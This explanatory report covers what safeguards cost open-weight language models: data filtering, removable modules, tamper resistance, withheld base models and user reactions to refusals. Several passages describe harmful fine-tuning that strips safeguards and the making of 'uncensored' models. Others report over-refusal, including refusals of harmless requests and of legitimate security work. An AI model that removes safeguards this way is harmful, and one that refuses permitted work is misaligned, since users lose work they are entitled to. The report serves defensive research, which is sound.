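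The researchers had a language model draw up a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. Over 90% of documents pass without being flagged, which keeps compute use low. A small language-model classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore harmless ones.

The strong version of the filter deletes every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak version filters the main phase the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions remove a lot of harmless science because the researchers preferred deleting too much to missing something dangerous.

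Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train a model. The filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips. The share should be even lower for a bigger model, because checking a document takes the same computing regardless of the model's size, while training takes more as the model grows. Developers would spend more if they needed many attempts to get the filter right or wanted human experts to label examples for each new subject. Even so, the computing bill is unlikely to deter a large developer.

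Filtering also reduces the supply of training data. Training the filtered models on 550 billion tokens required repeating a small part of the remaining text. The repetition seems to have done no harm here, but removing documents might do more harm to a developer who is already short of good scientific text.

The researchers based their finding of no general loss partly on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, leaving out four related to biology and medicine. They also tested models on everyday physical reasoning, predicting how ordinary situations continue, and supplying the last word of a long passage.

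The loss on the filtered subject was large, as the researchers intended. They measured it with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice version of this test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

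Some of this knowledge has ordinary uses. One sample question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone designing a gene therapy would want a model that can answer it.

A gene-therapy laboratory could offset part of the loss by giving the model relevant papers along with its question. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well in the researchers' open-book test, where each question came with a passage containing the answer.

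It is less clear that a leading model could be filtered without losing capability. The researchers stopped improving their models once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the test of dangerous biology, and did not try to match the best models of similar size. They also left out the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A much stronger model might have advanced skills that these models never acquired and that depend on the deleted text. Large developers' filtering does not settle the matter, because *Deep Ignorance* found that none of them had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

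Biology may also be an especially favorable test case for filtering, because a model can write good software without knowing how to modify a virus. Much of what helps someone attack a computer system, however, also helps a programmer secure one. Filtering out material on cyberattacks might therefore make a model generally less useful to the programmers whom open-weight developers most want to attract. *Deep Ignorance* includes no experiment on this.

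### Modules that the developer can delete

Filtering a model's training data removes knowledge for every user, including a virologist with a good reason to ask. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but would have to pay for another training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to get both models from one run. AE Studio, an American company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

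Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each restricted subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general weights, so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. Training on ordinary text always updates the general weights. The training program also occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

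Roland and colleagues discuss hosted models, where the company decides which modules each customer gets. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module it wanted to withhold before publishing, because anyone who downloaded the complete weights could use every module. The developer could keep the complete model on its servers for vetted laboratories.

Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary baseline trained on all the data:

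compute ratio = training the baseline needed to match the model ÷ the baseline's full training

A model with a ratio of 0.94 predicts text as well as the baseline did after 94% of its training. For general subjects and those the developer wants to keep, a ratio near 1 means the model lost almost no capability. For a deleted subject, a low ratio means the deletion worked.

The most precise figures come from a toy experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. On the other 44 topics, GRAM's ratio was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On topics whose module they kept, it was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for filtering. GRAM's additional capability loss over filtering was therefore equivalent to one or two percent of a training run.

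Deleting a module removed less than one might expect. Without the module for stories about deadlines, the model still had a ratio of 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model that was never trained on them. Children's stories have so much in common that a model can predict many of them well without being trained on any about the same topic.

In a variant of the experiment, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on them fixed. The general ratio stayed at around 0.88. This is a larger capability loss than in the main experiment, but adding topics did not seem to increase it.

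Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. General performance stayed close to the baseline. They found that GRAM outperformed filtering on the subjects they kept, possibly because it used the specialist texts three to four times as often.

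Finally, they trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General performance and performance on retained subjects stayed near the baseline at every size. When they deleted the virology module, the larger models fell further behind the baseline on virology than the smaller ones did. That is encouraging for safety, but a legitimate virologist using the published model would also lose more at larger sizes, relative to an unrestricted model of the same size. Even after the deletion, the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones.

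GRAM needed a fifth of the computing that five separately filtered models would have taken. An open-weight developer would usually save less. A company that wanted one restricted model to publish and one complete model for vetted customers would need two training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. If it wanted only the restricted model, it would save nothing. GRAM might still be worth using if the developer could not reliably label its data, because it removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering when Roland and colleagues left half the data unlabelled.

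The developer could also use adapters instead of modules. Roland and colleagues trained a filtered model and then taught it each restricted subject through a separate adapter. In most of their tests, this worked about as well as GRAM and needed a similar amount of computing, but it did worse than GRAM when they switched on several adapters at once. The approach appeals to an open-weight developer because it could publish the filtered model and keep the adapters to itself.

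These results don't show that a commercial model could use GRAM with little loss of capability. Anthropic calls them preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* and is unsure whether it will ever use the method in its products. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, and a small difference in prediction could accompany a larger one in programming or research. Roland and colleagues have also not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which it would need to do before most people would want it. Anthropic adds that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them.

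Roland and colleagues also tested the removal against a weak attacker. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of restricted text, while the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used around 305 million. GRAM withstood this attack about as well as filtering did. It is too early to know whether GRAM, which reduces capability only slightly, would also match filtering against a more determined attacker.

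### Turning a tax into time

A general loss of capability matters less to a developer that can make it up quickly, so one way to judge the size of the loss is by how long the field takes to improve by the same amount.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a capability index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed model, and four months behind it. If closing 8 points takes four months, models improve by about 2 points a month. A safeguard that lowered a model's score by 1 point would then set its developer back by about two weeks.

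Two weeks is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI arrived at four months by counting an open model as caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. The 8-point gap is a difference between estimated scores, so it makes more sense to divide it by six months than by four. That gives about 1.3 points a month, or a little over three weeks per point.

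Other figures also suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI finds that the best models overall have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point in just under four weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2, in January 2026. It released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, 83 days later, a gain of one point about every three and a half weeks.

The conversion assumes that progress is steady and that open-weight models improve at roughly the same rate as the best closed ones. It also assumes that the safeguard takes the same number of points off each new model without slowing work on the next. Under these assumptions, the developer would stay three or four weeks behind where it could have been. If the safeguard also delayed each release, such as by requiring months of extra testing, the developer would fall further behind than its index score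 indicated. The index is also an average, so a loss confined to programming could lower it only slightly and still drive programmers away.

TAR's losses cannot be converted this way. The 12.6 points that the biological version lost are percentage points on a single exam, MMLU, whereas Epoch AI's index has its own scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 about 158. Nobody seems to have published an index score for a model with TAR, filtered data or GRAM, so the capability loss in weeks is unknown for all three.

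A model with a compute ratio of 0.94 performs like a baseline that stopped training 6% early, so its developer could perhaps make up the loss with about 6% more training. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, that would be a real but manageable expense. But the 0.94 figure comes from a tiny model trained on children's stories, and the ratio for a large model could be quite different.

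When competing models score close together, even a 1-point tax could lower a developer's ranking before users noticed any difference. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 146.5, and an Alibaba model from July 2025 had 145.8. With a 1-point tax, GLM-5 would have ranked below both. But the margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so nobody could have been confident that the taxed model was worse.

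## What tamper resistance costs people who fine-tune

A tamper-resistance safeguard can leave a model's benchmark scores intact and still make the model a poor choice for someone who wants to fine-tune it. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same procedure on different data. In both, a program shows the model examples and adjusts its weights to reduce its error on them. A safeguard that makes this procedure fail on nerve gas recipes might also make it fail on insurance claims.

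When tamper resistance makes fine-tuning work less well, it affects people who make derivatives or build private models for their own products, and open-weight developers particularly want those users. The loss is also easier to notice than a slightly lower benchmark score, because someone who fine-tunes two models on the same data and tests both will soon know which one is worse.

### The trainability condition

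*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a good defence. Harmful fine-tuning must fail, or at least take more steps than an attacker's budget allows (resistance). The model must perform about as well as before on harmless tasks (stability). The defence must work against harmful data the developer never saw (generalization). People must still be able to fine-tune the model on harmless data (trainability).

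To test trainability, one fine-tunes a protected model M* and the same model without protection, M, on a harmless task. If *g* is the score on that task, the condition is

*g*(M* after *t*₁ steps) ≈ *g*(M after *t*₂ steps), with |*t*₁ − *t*₂| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Both the score and the training needed to reach it count. A protected model that needed ten times as many steps to reach the same score would fail, because its users would have to pay for the extra computing.

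Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, since a defence without it would still stop harmful fine-tuning. But they warn that people would want to undo such a defence just to do harmless training. A frustrated programmer might publish a copy with the defence removed, and people who want to misuse the model could download it.

Rosati and colleagues' own demonstration failed the condition that a defended model can still learn harmless tasks. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, to prefer refusals over harmful answers. After 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, GPT-4 rated its answers as no more harmful than before, though by then they were mostly strings of disconnected words. The defence had not made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, but the model could no longer learn the harmless test task of turning sentences about video games into structured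 data. Rosati and colleagues meant this only as an illustration, but a developer who checked only general capability would have missed the problem.

### Models that resist fine-tuning or collapse under it

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, had already proposed a defence that would make harmful fine-tuning require so much data or computing that an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender, while leaving it no worse at identifying their profession. This is encouraging, but one harmless task is weak evidence about the many tasks for which people fine-tune modern models.

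Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, developed what they call non-fine-tunable learning for models that classify or generate images. Their training program simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, written φ, and looks for weights θ that minimize

−L(φ(θ); restricted data) + μ · L(θ; original data).

L is the model's error, and μ sets how much the original task counts. The formula rewards a high error on restricted data after the attack and a low error on the original data before any fine-tuning. It does not reward the ability to learn a new harmless task, and Deng and colleagues do not list that ability among their goals. This may suit an image classifier that people use as it is, but many people download a language model to teach it something new.

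Later methods do aim to keep harmless fine-tuning easy. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analysed simple linear models. One can picture the error on harmful data as a landscape in which fine-tuning walks downhill. The condition number κ is the ratio between the landscape's sharpest and gentlest curvature. If the landscape is a single smooth bowl, then for a standard step size

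(distance to the bottom after *t* steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (distance at the start)².

Ten steps reduce the right-hand side to 35% of its starting value when κ is 10, but only to 99% when κ is 1,000. The idea is to make κ large for harmful tasks without changing it for others.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit, so an attacker might still reduce the loss quickly. Their method, BECON, also flattens the loss landscape around the released weights, so that each step of harmful fine-tuning gains little. BECON's training formula uses only harmful requests, with harmful answers or refusals, and has no term for harmless fine-tuning, so one has to test whether harmless fine-tuning still works.

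*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) instead introduces SEAM, a method that trains the model so that reducing its error on harmful data moves the weights in the opposite direction from reducing its error on harmless data. An attacker who improves the model at harmful tasks therefore makes it worse at everything else. Under a strong attack, the model's average score on four general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%. Harmless training should in principle be unaffected, since it moves the weights the other way.

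Wang and colleagues also describe three related methods. After harmful fine-tuning, CTRAP makes a model repeat a fixed token, and SDD makes its answers worse. Token Buncher defends against harmful reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for results instead of showing it answers to imitate.

### What the measurements show

The most direct measurements come from SEAM and BECON. Each team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, with and without its own safeguard. The table gives the percentage scores after harmless fine-tuning.

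| Harmless task | SEAM: without → with | BECON: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive (SST2) | 94.0 → 94.4 | 93.9 → 93.5 |
| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 90.0 → 89.7 | 84.1 → 88.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.8 → 17.3 | 18.2 → 16.0 |
| Following general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 → 43.7 | not reported |

These results are good for both methods, but the tests are not very demanding. The film-review task is so easy that it could hardly show whether a safeguard makes fine-tuning less effective. When Nguyen and colleagues compared five training methods on three models, every score on that task fell between 91.7% and 94.8%. Rosati and colleagues had recommended testing with tasks that models do badly on until someone fine-tunes them.

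Mathematics is the only task on which both protected models did worse. SEAM lost about a twelfth of its score and BECON about an eighth. Either drop could be due to chance, because a score of 18% has a standard error of 1.2 points on a test of about a thousand questions. Still, two different methods lost the most on the same task, which is also the one that needs the most reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON does not fully preserve trainability across tasks.

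Both comparisons give final scores but not the number of training steps needed to reach them. They therefore cover only half of the trainability condition, because a protected model could have matched an unprotected model's score while learning more slowly.

The measured loss in performance also depends on the model used for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues ran another experiment where a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's behalf, and compared BECON with a model that had gone through ordinary refusal training. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, that model scored 12.2% on school mathematics, while BECON scored 16.0%. The unprotected model in the table, which scored 18.2%, apparently had no refusal training. If the set-ups are otherwise alike, ordinary refusal training lowered the score by about 6 points and BECON by only about 2. A developer that already trains its models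 to refuse, as most do, might lose nothing by switching to BECON.

The evidence for TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, is weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts for two passes. Accuracy on school economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the model with the biological safeguard and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the one with the chemical safeguard. Neither model regained much dangerous knowledge. But they didn't fine-tune an unprotected model for comparison, so the results don't show whether it would have gained more. Some of the gain may also be economics that the models knew before TAR lowered their general scores.

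In *TAMPERBENCH*, the largest comparison of defences, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on harmless data to test whether this weakened the safeguards. Their main results report the models' harmfulness and general ability after fine-tuning, but not how well the models learned the harmless task.

A safeguard that barely obstructs harmless users is also less impressive if its protection is weak. When an attacker fine-tuned a model protected by BECON on a harmful dataset, the model gave harmful answers to 1% of test requests after five passes through the data and 50% after 50 passes. Hossain and colleagues did not test BECON or SEAM, but they did attack SDD, and malicious fine-tuning made the protected model almost as harmful as an undefended one. A safeguard strong enough to stop a determined attacker might also obstruct harmless users much more than SEAM and BECON seem to.

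These tests use small models and short tasks, and they train the models to imitate examples, which is unlike the work of a company that spends months turning a large open-weight model into a commercial product. If such a company relied on reinforcement learning, a defence like Token Buncher might matter more to it than any of the scores above.

### Who bears the tax

A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service would probably notice little effect from tamper resistance. Sorting complaints by subject is much like sorting news stories, and judging whether a customer is angry is much like judging whether a film review is negative.

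A company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose might even be better off with tamper resistance, because it may limit the accidental damage that fine-tuning does to refusals. Few companies want their customer-service assistant to explain how to make a weapon, so tamper resistance could be a selling point for such companies. Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and found that, after harmless fine-tuning, a Llama model averaged 0.26 with the CRL defence and 0.35 without it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless questions about sensitive subjects and found that a model protected by SEAM still refused 98% of unsafe requests, compared with 90% for the unprotected model.

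Biologists are in a much worse position. If they need the text that the developer wants to keep out of the model, the fine-tunability tax and tamper resistance are the same thing, because a vaccine laboratory needs the same extra training steps as an attacker to teach the model virology. With a filtered model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, that might mean thousands of steps. The laboratory could probably afford the computing, but publishing its model would also give others a way around the safeguard.

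Tamper resistance could cause problems for clinicians who aren't trying to teach the model anything dangerous. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that anyone fine-tuning a TAR model must keep text on the restricted subject out of their data, or the model may perform poorly. A hospital that trains on its own medical notes can hardly remove every mention of infectious disease, so it might end up with a model that performs poorly and not know why.

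SEAM seems more forgiving. When Wang and colleagues made a fifth of the training data harmful, the model averaged 50.8% on general tests, compared with 51.5% when all the data was harmless. However, they used fairly mild training, and the harmful examples were answers to dangerous questions, not medical notes.

A safeguard that generalizes well can make it harder to fine-tune a model on legitimate data close to a restricted subject. Wang and colleagues built a version of SEAM with seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the other categories in their dataset. At high learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step), the model still collapsed. Developers want a safeguard to generalize this way, but it also means that data outside the categories used to build the safeguard can make the model collapse. Someone who trains a model to recognize malware cannot easily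 find out in advance whether their data will do this.

SEAM wrongly refused 16% of safe requests before fine-tuning on the sensitive but harmless questions and 8% afterwards, and its general scores did not fall. Users who only want fewer mistaken refusals may therefore be able to get them. But a security researcher may need to train on working exploit code, which is different from a question that only sounds dangerous.

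### Missing knowledge and removable modules

Pretraining data filtering adds no mechanism that resists fine-tuning, so a filtered model should learn customer service as easily as an unfiltered one. For a biologist, though, the filtered model lacks the background knowledge that fine-tuning normally builds on. A thousand good laboratory reports can teach a model how to write a report, but they will not teach it much of the virology that the reports leave unexplained.

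Developers may also struggle to limit this loss to people working on the most dangerous subjects. Casper and colleagues think current evidence suggests that filtering out whole scientific or engineering fields gives durable protection, while filtering out niche topics does not. If they are right, an effective filter has to affect many people who have no interest in weapons.

Fine-tuning may also restore less of the missing knowledge in larger models. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned filtered and GRAM models of several sizes on virology, the larger ones recovered less relative to an unrestricted model of the same size.

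Removable modules could save a virologist from having to retrain the model. With GRAM, the developer could leave the virology module out of the public release and send it to vetted laboratories. A laboratory could run everything on its own machines, which matters if it works with patient records. Modules work in any combination, so four of them give sixteen versions of the model, and a hospital could have the virology module without the one for cyberattacks.

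The weakness of this plan is that a module is a file that could leak. Henderson and colleagues recall that Meta gave its original Llama model only to applicants who agreed to its terms, and that the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If a virology module leaked, anyone with the public model could restore the missing knowledge without any training. Ordinary filtering does not carry this risk, because there is no such file to steal. Vetting would also take time and probably exclude some students and small companies, and it is unclear whether a module would still work properly after someone fine-tuned the rest of the model.

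### Withheld base models

A developer can also obstruct derivatives without tamper-resistance training, by publishing the finished model but not the base model. The main training run produces the base model, which predicts text but has not yet learned to hold a conversation or refuse requests. Some people prefer to start from this version because they want to build an assistant with its own style and rules, and would otherwise have to train away the developer's. Without it, they have to work around the finished model's habits or choose another model. This does not affect a company that only wants to adjust the finished assistant.

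Developers have a safety reason to withhold the base model. Rosati and colleagues describe how people made "uncensored" models such as WizardLM-13B-Uncensored by training a base model on ordinary instructions and answers, after deleting the examples meant to teach safe behavior. They did not have to remove any refusal behavior, since the base model had none.

But withholding the base model does not seem to make tampering reliably harder. Hossain and colleagues attacked base and finished versions of the same models. After malicious fine-tuning, the finished version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version, and other sizes of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern. The finished versions of Meta's Llama 3, however, usually ended up slightly more harmful than the base versions. They refused about as often, but their harmful answers were better.

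No one seems to have published measurements of how much harder harmless fine-tuning becomes without the base model. Withholding it probably makes things harder mostly for researchers and people who build their own assistants. They are a small share of users but may make many of the more ambitious derivatives, so a developer who withheld the base model could lose some of those derivatives and gain little protection.

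## Whether users leave a model because of its safeguards

Users leave a model over a safeguard only if they can switch to another model and dislike the safeguard enough to do so. How easily they can switch depends mostly on how they use the model.

### Hosted users and everyone else

In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hosted models. By August, according to Lambert and Brand, they handled none. The figures cover only each month's top ten models, so they may slightly understate Meta's remaining use, but Meta still lost most of its share on OpenRouter in about seven months.

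Downloads from Hugging Face change much more slowly. No model published in 2026 had reached the site's 25 most downloaded by August, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire. One small, long-established model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It converts text into lists of numbers so that software can search documents by meaning.

A programmer who uses a hosted model through OpenRouter, which offers more than 300, can often switch to another by changing the model's name in one line of code, and can switch back just as easily. Switching is harder for a business that has indexed ten million documents with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Another model would produce different numbers for the same text, so the business would have to process all the documents again. A company that has fine-tuned Llama for its own product would have to repeat the fine-tuning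 on the new model, test the result and perhaps buy different hardware. Neither has much reason to switch if its current product works.

OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate how readily users switch models, because its business is to make switching easy and its customers presumably chose it partly for that reason. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) concludes from its records that switching is easy and that users are eager to experiment, but several of the researchers work at OpenRouter.

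Some hosted users stay with a model. About 40% of the people who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who joined later. Both models are closed. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the first model able to do a particular job keeps the people who needed that job done, because they build their systems around it. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never attracted such a group, and its users left at about the same rate whichever month they joined. Some of DeepSeek's users left and then came back, apparently after trying the alternatives. A user who leaves because of a safeguard might also come back if the rival model turns out to be worse.

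Companies can also stop using a model for some tasks and keep it for others. 龙 cites a June 2026 report in which analysts at the bank UBS describe businesses sending simple tasks to cheap models and saving expensive ones for difficult work. If one model refused certain requests, such a business could send only those to another model. The developer of the strict model would then lose a small part of the customer's spending.

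Llama's hosted share collapsed after the release of Llama 4, according to Lambert and Brand, and a series of Chinese models took Meta's place. This shows how fast users can switch models, but it is not evidence that they leave because of safeguards. The Chinese models were strong and often cheap, which is enough to explain the switch.

### Small differences in capability

The best Chinese models have a smaller lead over the best American ones on tests than in downloads. Lambert and Brand think this is because small leads in performance can produce large leads in adoption.

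Programmers on hosted services seem to respond to small differences between models. Aubakirova and colleagues find that modest changes in quality or speed can shift shares of programming work from week to week. Chinese models did most of the open-model coding on OpenRouter in mid-2025. Western models had overtaken them by the last quarter, but the Western share then slipped again.

Downloads fit the theory less well. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost equal scores on Epoch AI's capability index, but thirty days after release GLM-5 had 4.4 million downloads and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 114,000. By 23 May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had reached 16 million, about twice as many as GLM-5 had after 90 days. Capability can hardly explain both the early gap and its reversal, since neither model's weights had changed. The comparison is imperfect because the models came out at different times and faced different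 rivals. Still, it suggests that other influences on downloads could easily hide the effect of a one-point capability loss from safeguards, even if that loss led some programmers on OpenRouter to switch models.

### What people think of refusals

The evidence on refusals is much better. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where people can also declare a tie between the two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model to classify the rest. The model was 88% accurate on a test set. The categories separated ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request seems harmful or inappropriate, from technical ones, where it lacks the ability or information to help.

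| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won the vote | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | not applicable |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Help with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |

After controlling for the models involved and the length of their answers, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raises its chance of losing by 32. The penalty is large, but refusals are rare. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that refused 2.7% of requests would lose about six points on a chess-style rating like Arena's, and one that refused 10% would lose about 24. A six-point loss might move a model down a place in a crowded ranking, while a 24-point loss would be easy to notice.

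Most of the refusals in Pasch's data also did little for safety. An OpenAI tool for detecting harmful content flagged only 30% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters chose the refusal 7% of the time when the tool had not flagged the request, 11% when it had, and 15% when it had flagged the request as illicit. They still usually preferred the other answer, but a safeguard that blocked only serious harm would seldom have caused a refusal.

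The difference between ethical and technical refusals may matter for filtered models. A model that never learned virology might say it doesn't know the answer, and Pasch finds that technical refusals lower the chance of winning by 21 points, compared with 37 for ethical ones. These technical refusals are only loosely comparable to a filtered model's, because many concern things like the current price of gold, which users don't expect a model to have memorized. A filtered model might also make up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

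Developers can reduce the penalty by wording refusals better. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that explaining occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants who saw refusals did not rate the model's other answers significantly differently from those who saw none, though their average satisfaction across all answers was still slightly lower. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), another user study, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. These changes don't affect how hard a safeguard is to remove, so a developer could combine them with any of the tamper-resistance methods.

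Users can also dislike an answer without leaving the model. Arena's voters choose between two free answers and lose nothing by rejecting one. They may keep using a model that annoys them once a month if it does everything else well.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, come closer to measuring switching. They used Arena votes to estimate how much people value good answers, how often they want to make risky requests, and how the prospect of a refusal affects their choice of model. They then predicted market shares under different refusal policies. Closed models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they also refused more, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. If every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, the closed models could gain share. These predictions are based on votes, and the study did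 not observe which models the voters chose for daily use. Still, they suggest that permissiveness is part of what some open-weight developers offer, and that a developer who gave it up would mainly lose users with risky requests.

Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, while investigating the 2026 attack on its systems. GLM-5.2 also let it keep the attack data on its own machines. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports a programmer's claim that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the work. Kimi K3 also cost about a third as much as Anthropic's Fable 5, but the lower price would not have mattered if only Fable 5 had done the job. In both cases, users switched because a model refused a legitimate task they needed done. It is unclear whether either stopped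 using the models that refused for other work.

### Role-play, programming and very little virology

The number of users a safeguard annoys depends on what people use the model for. Aubakirova and colleagues estimate that about 52% of the tokens open models handle on OpenRouter are for role-play, which covers interactive fiction, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming is second, at 15 to 20%.

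These estimates come from software that sorted about 0.25% of requests by subject. The requests came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, so anyone who wanted privacy could stay out of the sample. Aubakirova and colleagues also had no data from people who run models on their own computers. Both groups might well include many people who use open models for sexual material, so the sample could understate how common that use is.

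Across open and closed models, the software labelled 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content. If the proportion is the same for open models alone, adult role-play makes up about 8% of the tokens they process on OpenRouter. Violence and crime are also common in fiction, so a model that refuses too readily could irritate many users besides those engaged in adult role-play.

Role-play users on OpenRouter moved from closed models to open ones during 2025. Closed models' share of role-play fell from around 70% in May to 42% by late 2025, while Western open models' share rose from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models appeal to these users partly because they have fewer content restrictions. That is plausible, but role-play also uses a lot of tokens, so low prices may matter just as much.

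Biology makes up very little of the data. Aubakirova and colleagues found that 80.4% of tokens in the science category concerned machine learning and AI, which left about a fifth of a fairly small category for all other sciences, including biology. Health is a separate category, and some medical questions may need knowledge that a filter would remove. Even so, a safeguard confined to dangerous biology would affect a tiny fraction of what people ask open models to do, while one that covered sex and violence could affect a large part of it.

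The effect of a safeguard would also depend on what people use a developer's models for. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter, while programming made up 40 to 60% of Qwen's. If both developers trained their models to refuse violent fiction, DeepSeek would probably lose more usage. A safeguard that made a model worse at code would be a greater risk for Qwen.

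### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known case of users rejecting a filtered release is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model that generates images from text. The British company Stability AI released it in November 2022, about a month after version 1.5.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of captioned images. The company filtered this pretraining data by dropping any image that a program rated more than 10% likely to be sexually explicit. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, argued that an open model should not be able to generate both children and nudity, since anyone could combine the two.

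Many users complained furiously that the new model was bad at nudity and human bodies, no longer recognized many celebrities, and could not imitate popular artists. Their usual example of such an artist was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator whose name had become common in prompts.

The filter explains only some of this. A threshold of 10% removes many harmless pictures along with the explicit ones, and Stability AI soon acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data. This made the model worse at drawing people, one of the most common requests to an image model. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, avoided a general loss of capability partly because few ordinary tasks depend on documents about dangerous biology.

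The artists' styles disappeared mainly because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a written description into numbers for the image generator. Version 1.5 used an encoder from OpenAI, which had apparently been trained on many artists' names alongside their work. Version 2.0 used one that LAION, the non-profit behind the image collection, had trained on its own data, and this encoder linked the names to styles less reliably. Mostaque said that Stability AI had not filtered out artists. Users who thought the company had censored Rutkowski were therefore blaming a safeguard for the effect of an unrelated engineering decision.

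Version 2.1 followed two weeks after 2.0. Stability AI trained the model further on data with a much looser filter, which dropped images only if they scored above 98%. The company advertised better anatomy and a wider range of art styles, but it kept the new encoder.

Version 2.1 did not win most users back, and throughout 2023 hobbyists continued to build many of their most popular models on version 1.5. If the strict filter had been the main problem, version 2.1 would probably have won most of them back, so this is some evidence that the encoder mattered more. There are at least two other explanations. Version 2.1 had learned mostly from the strictly filtered data, so it was probably still worse at nudity than version 1.5. Users had also accumulated add-ons for version 1.5, such as characters and styles, which they would have had to replace because they generally did not work with the new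 encoder.

Stability AI's next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023, used both OpenAI's encoder and a larger LAION-style one. SDXL attracted far more derivatives than version 2 had, but it was also a much better model, so this comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect either.

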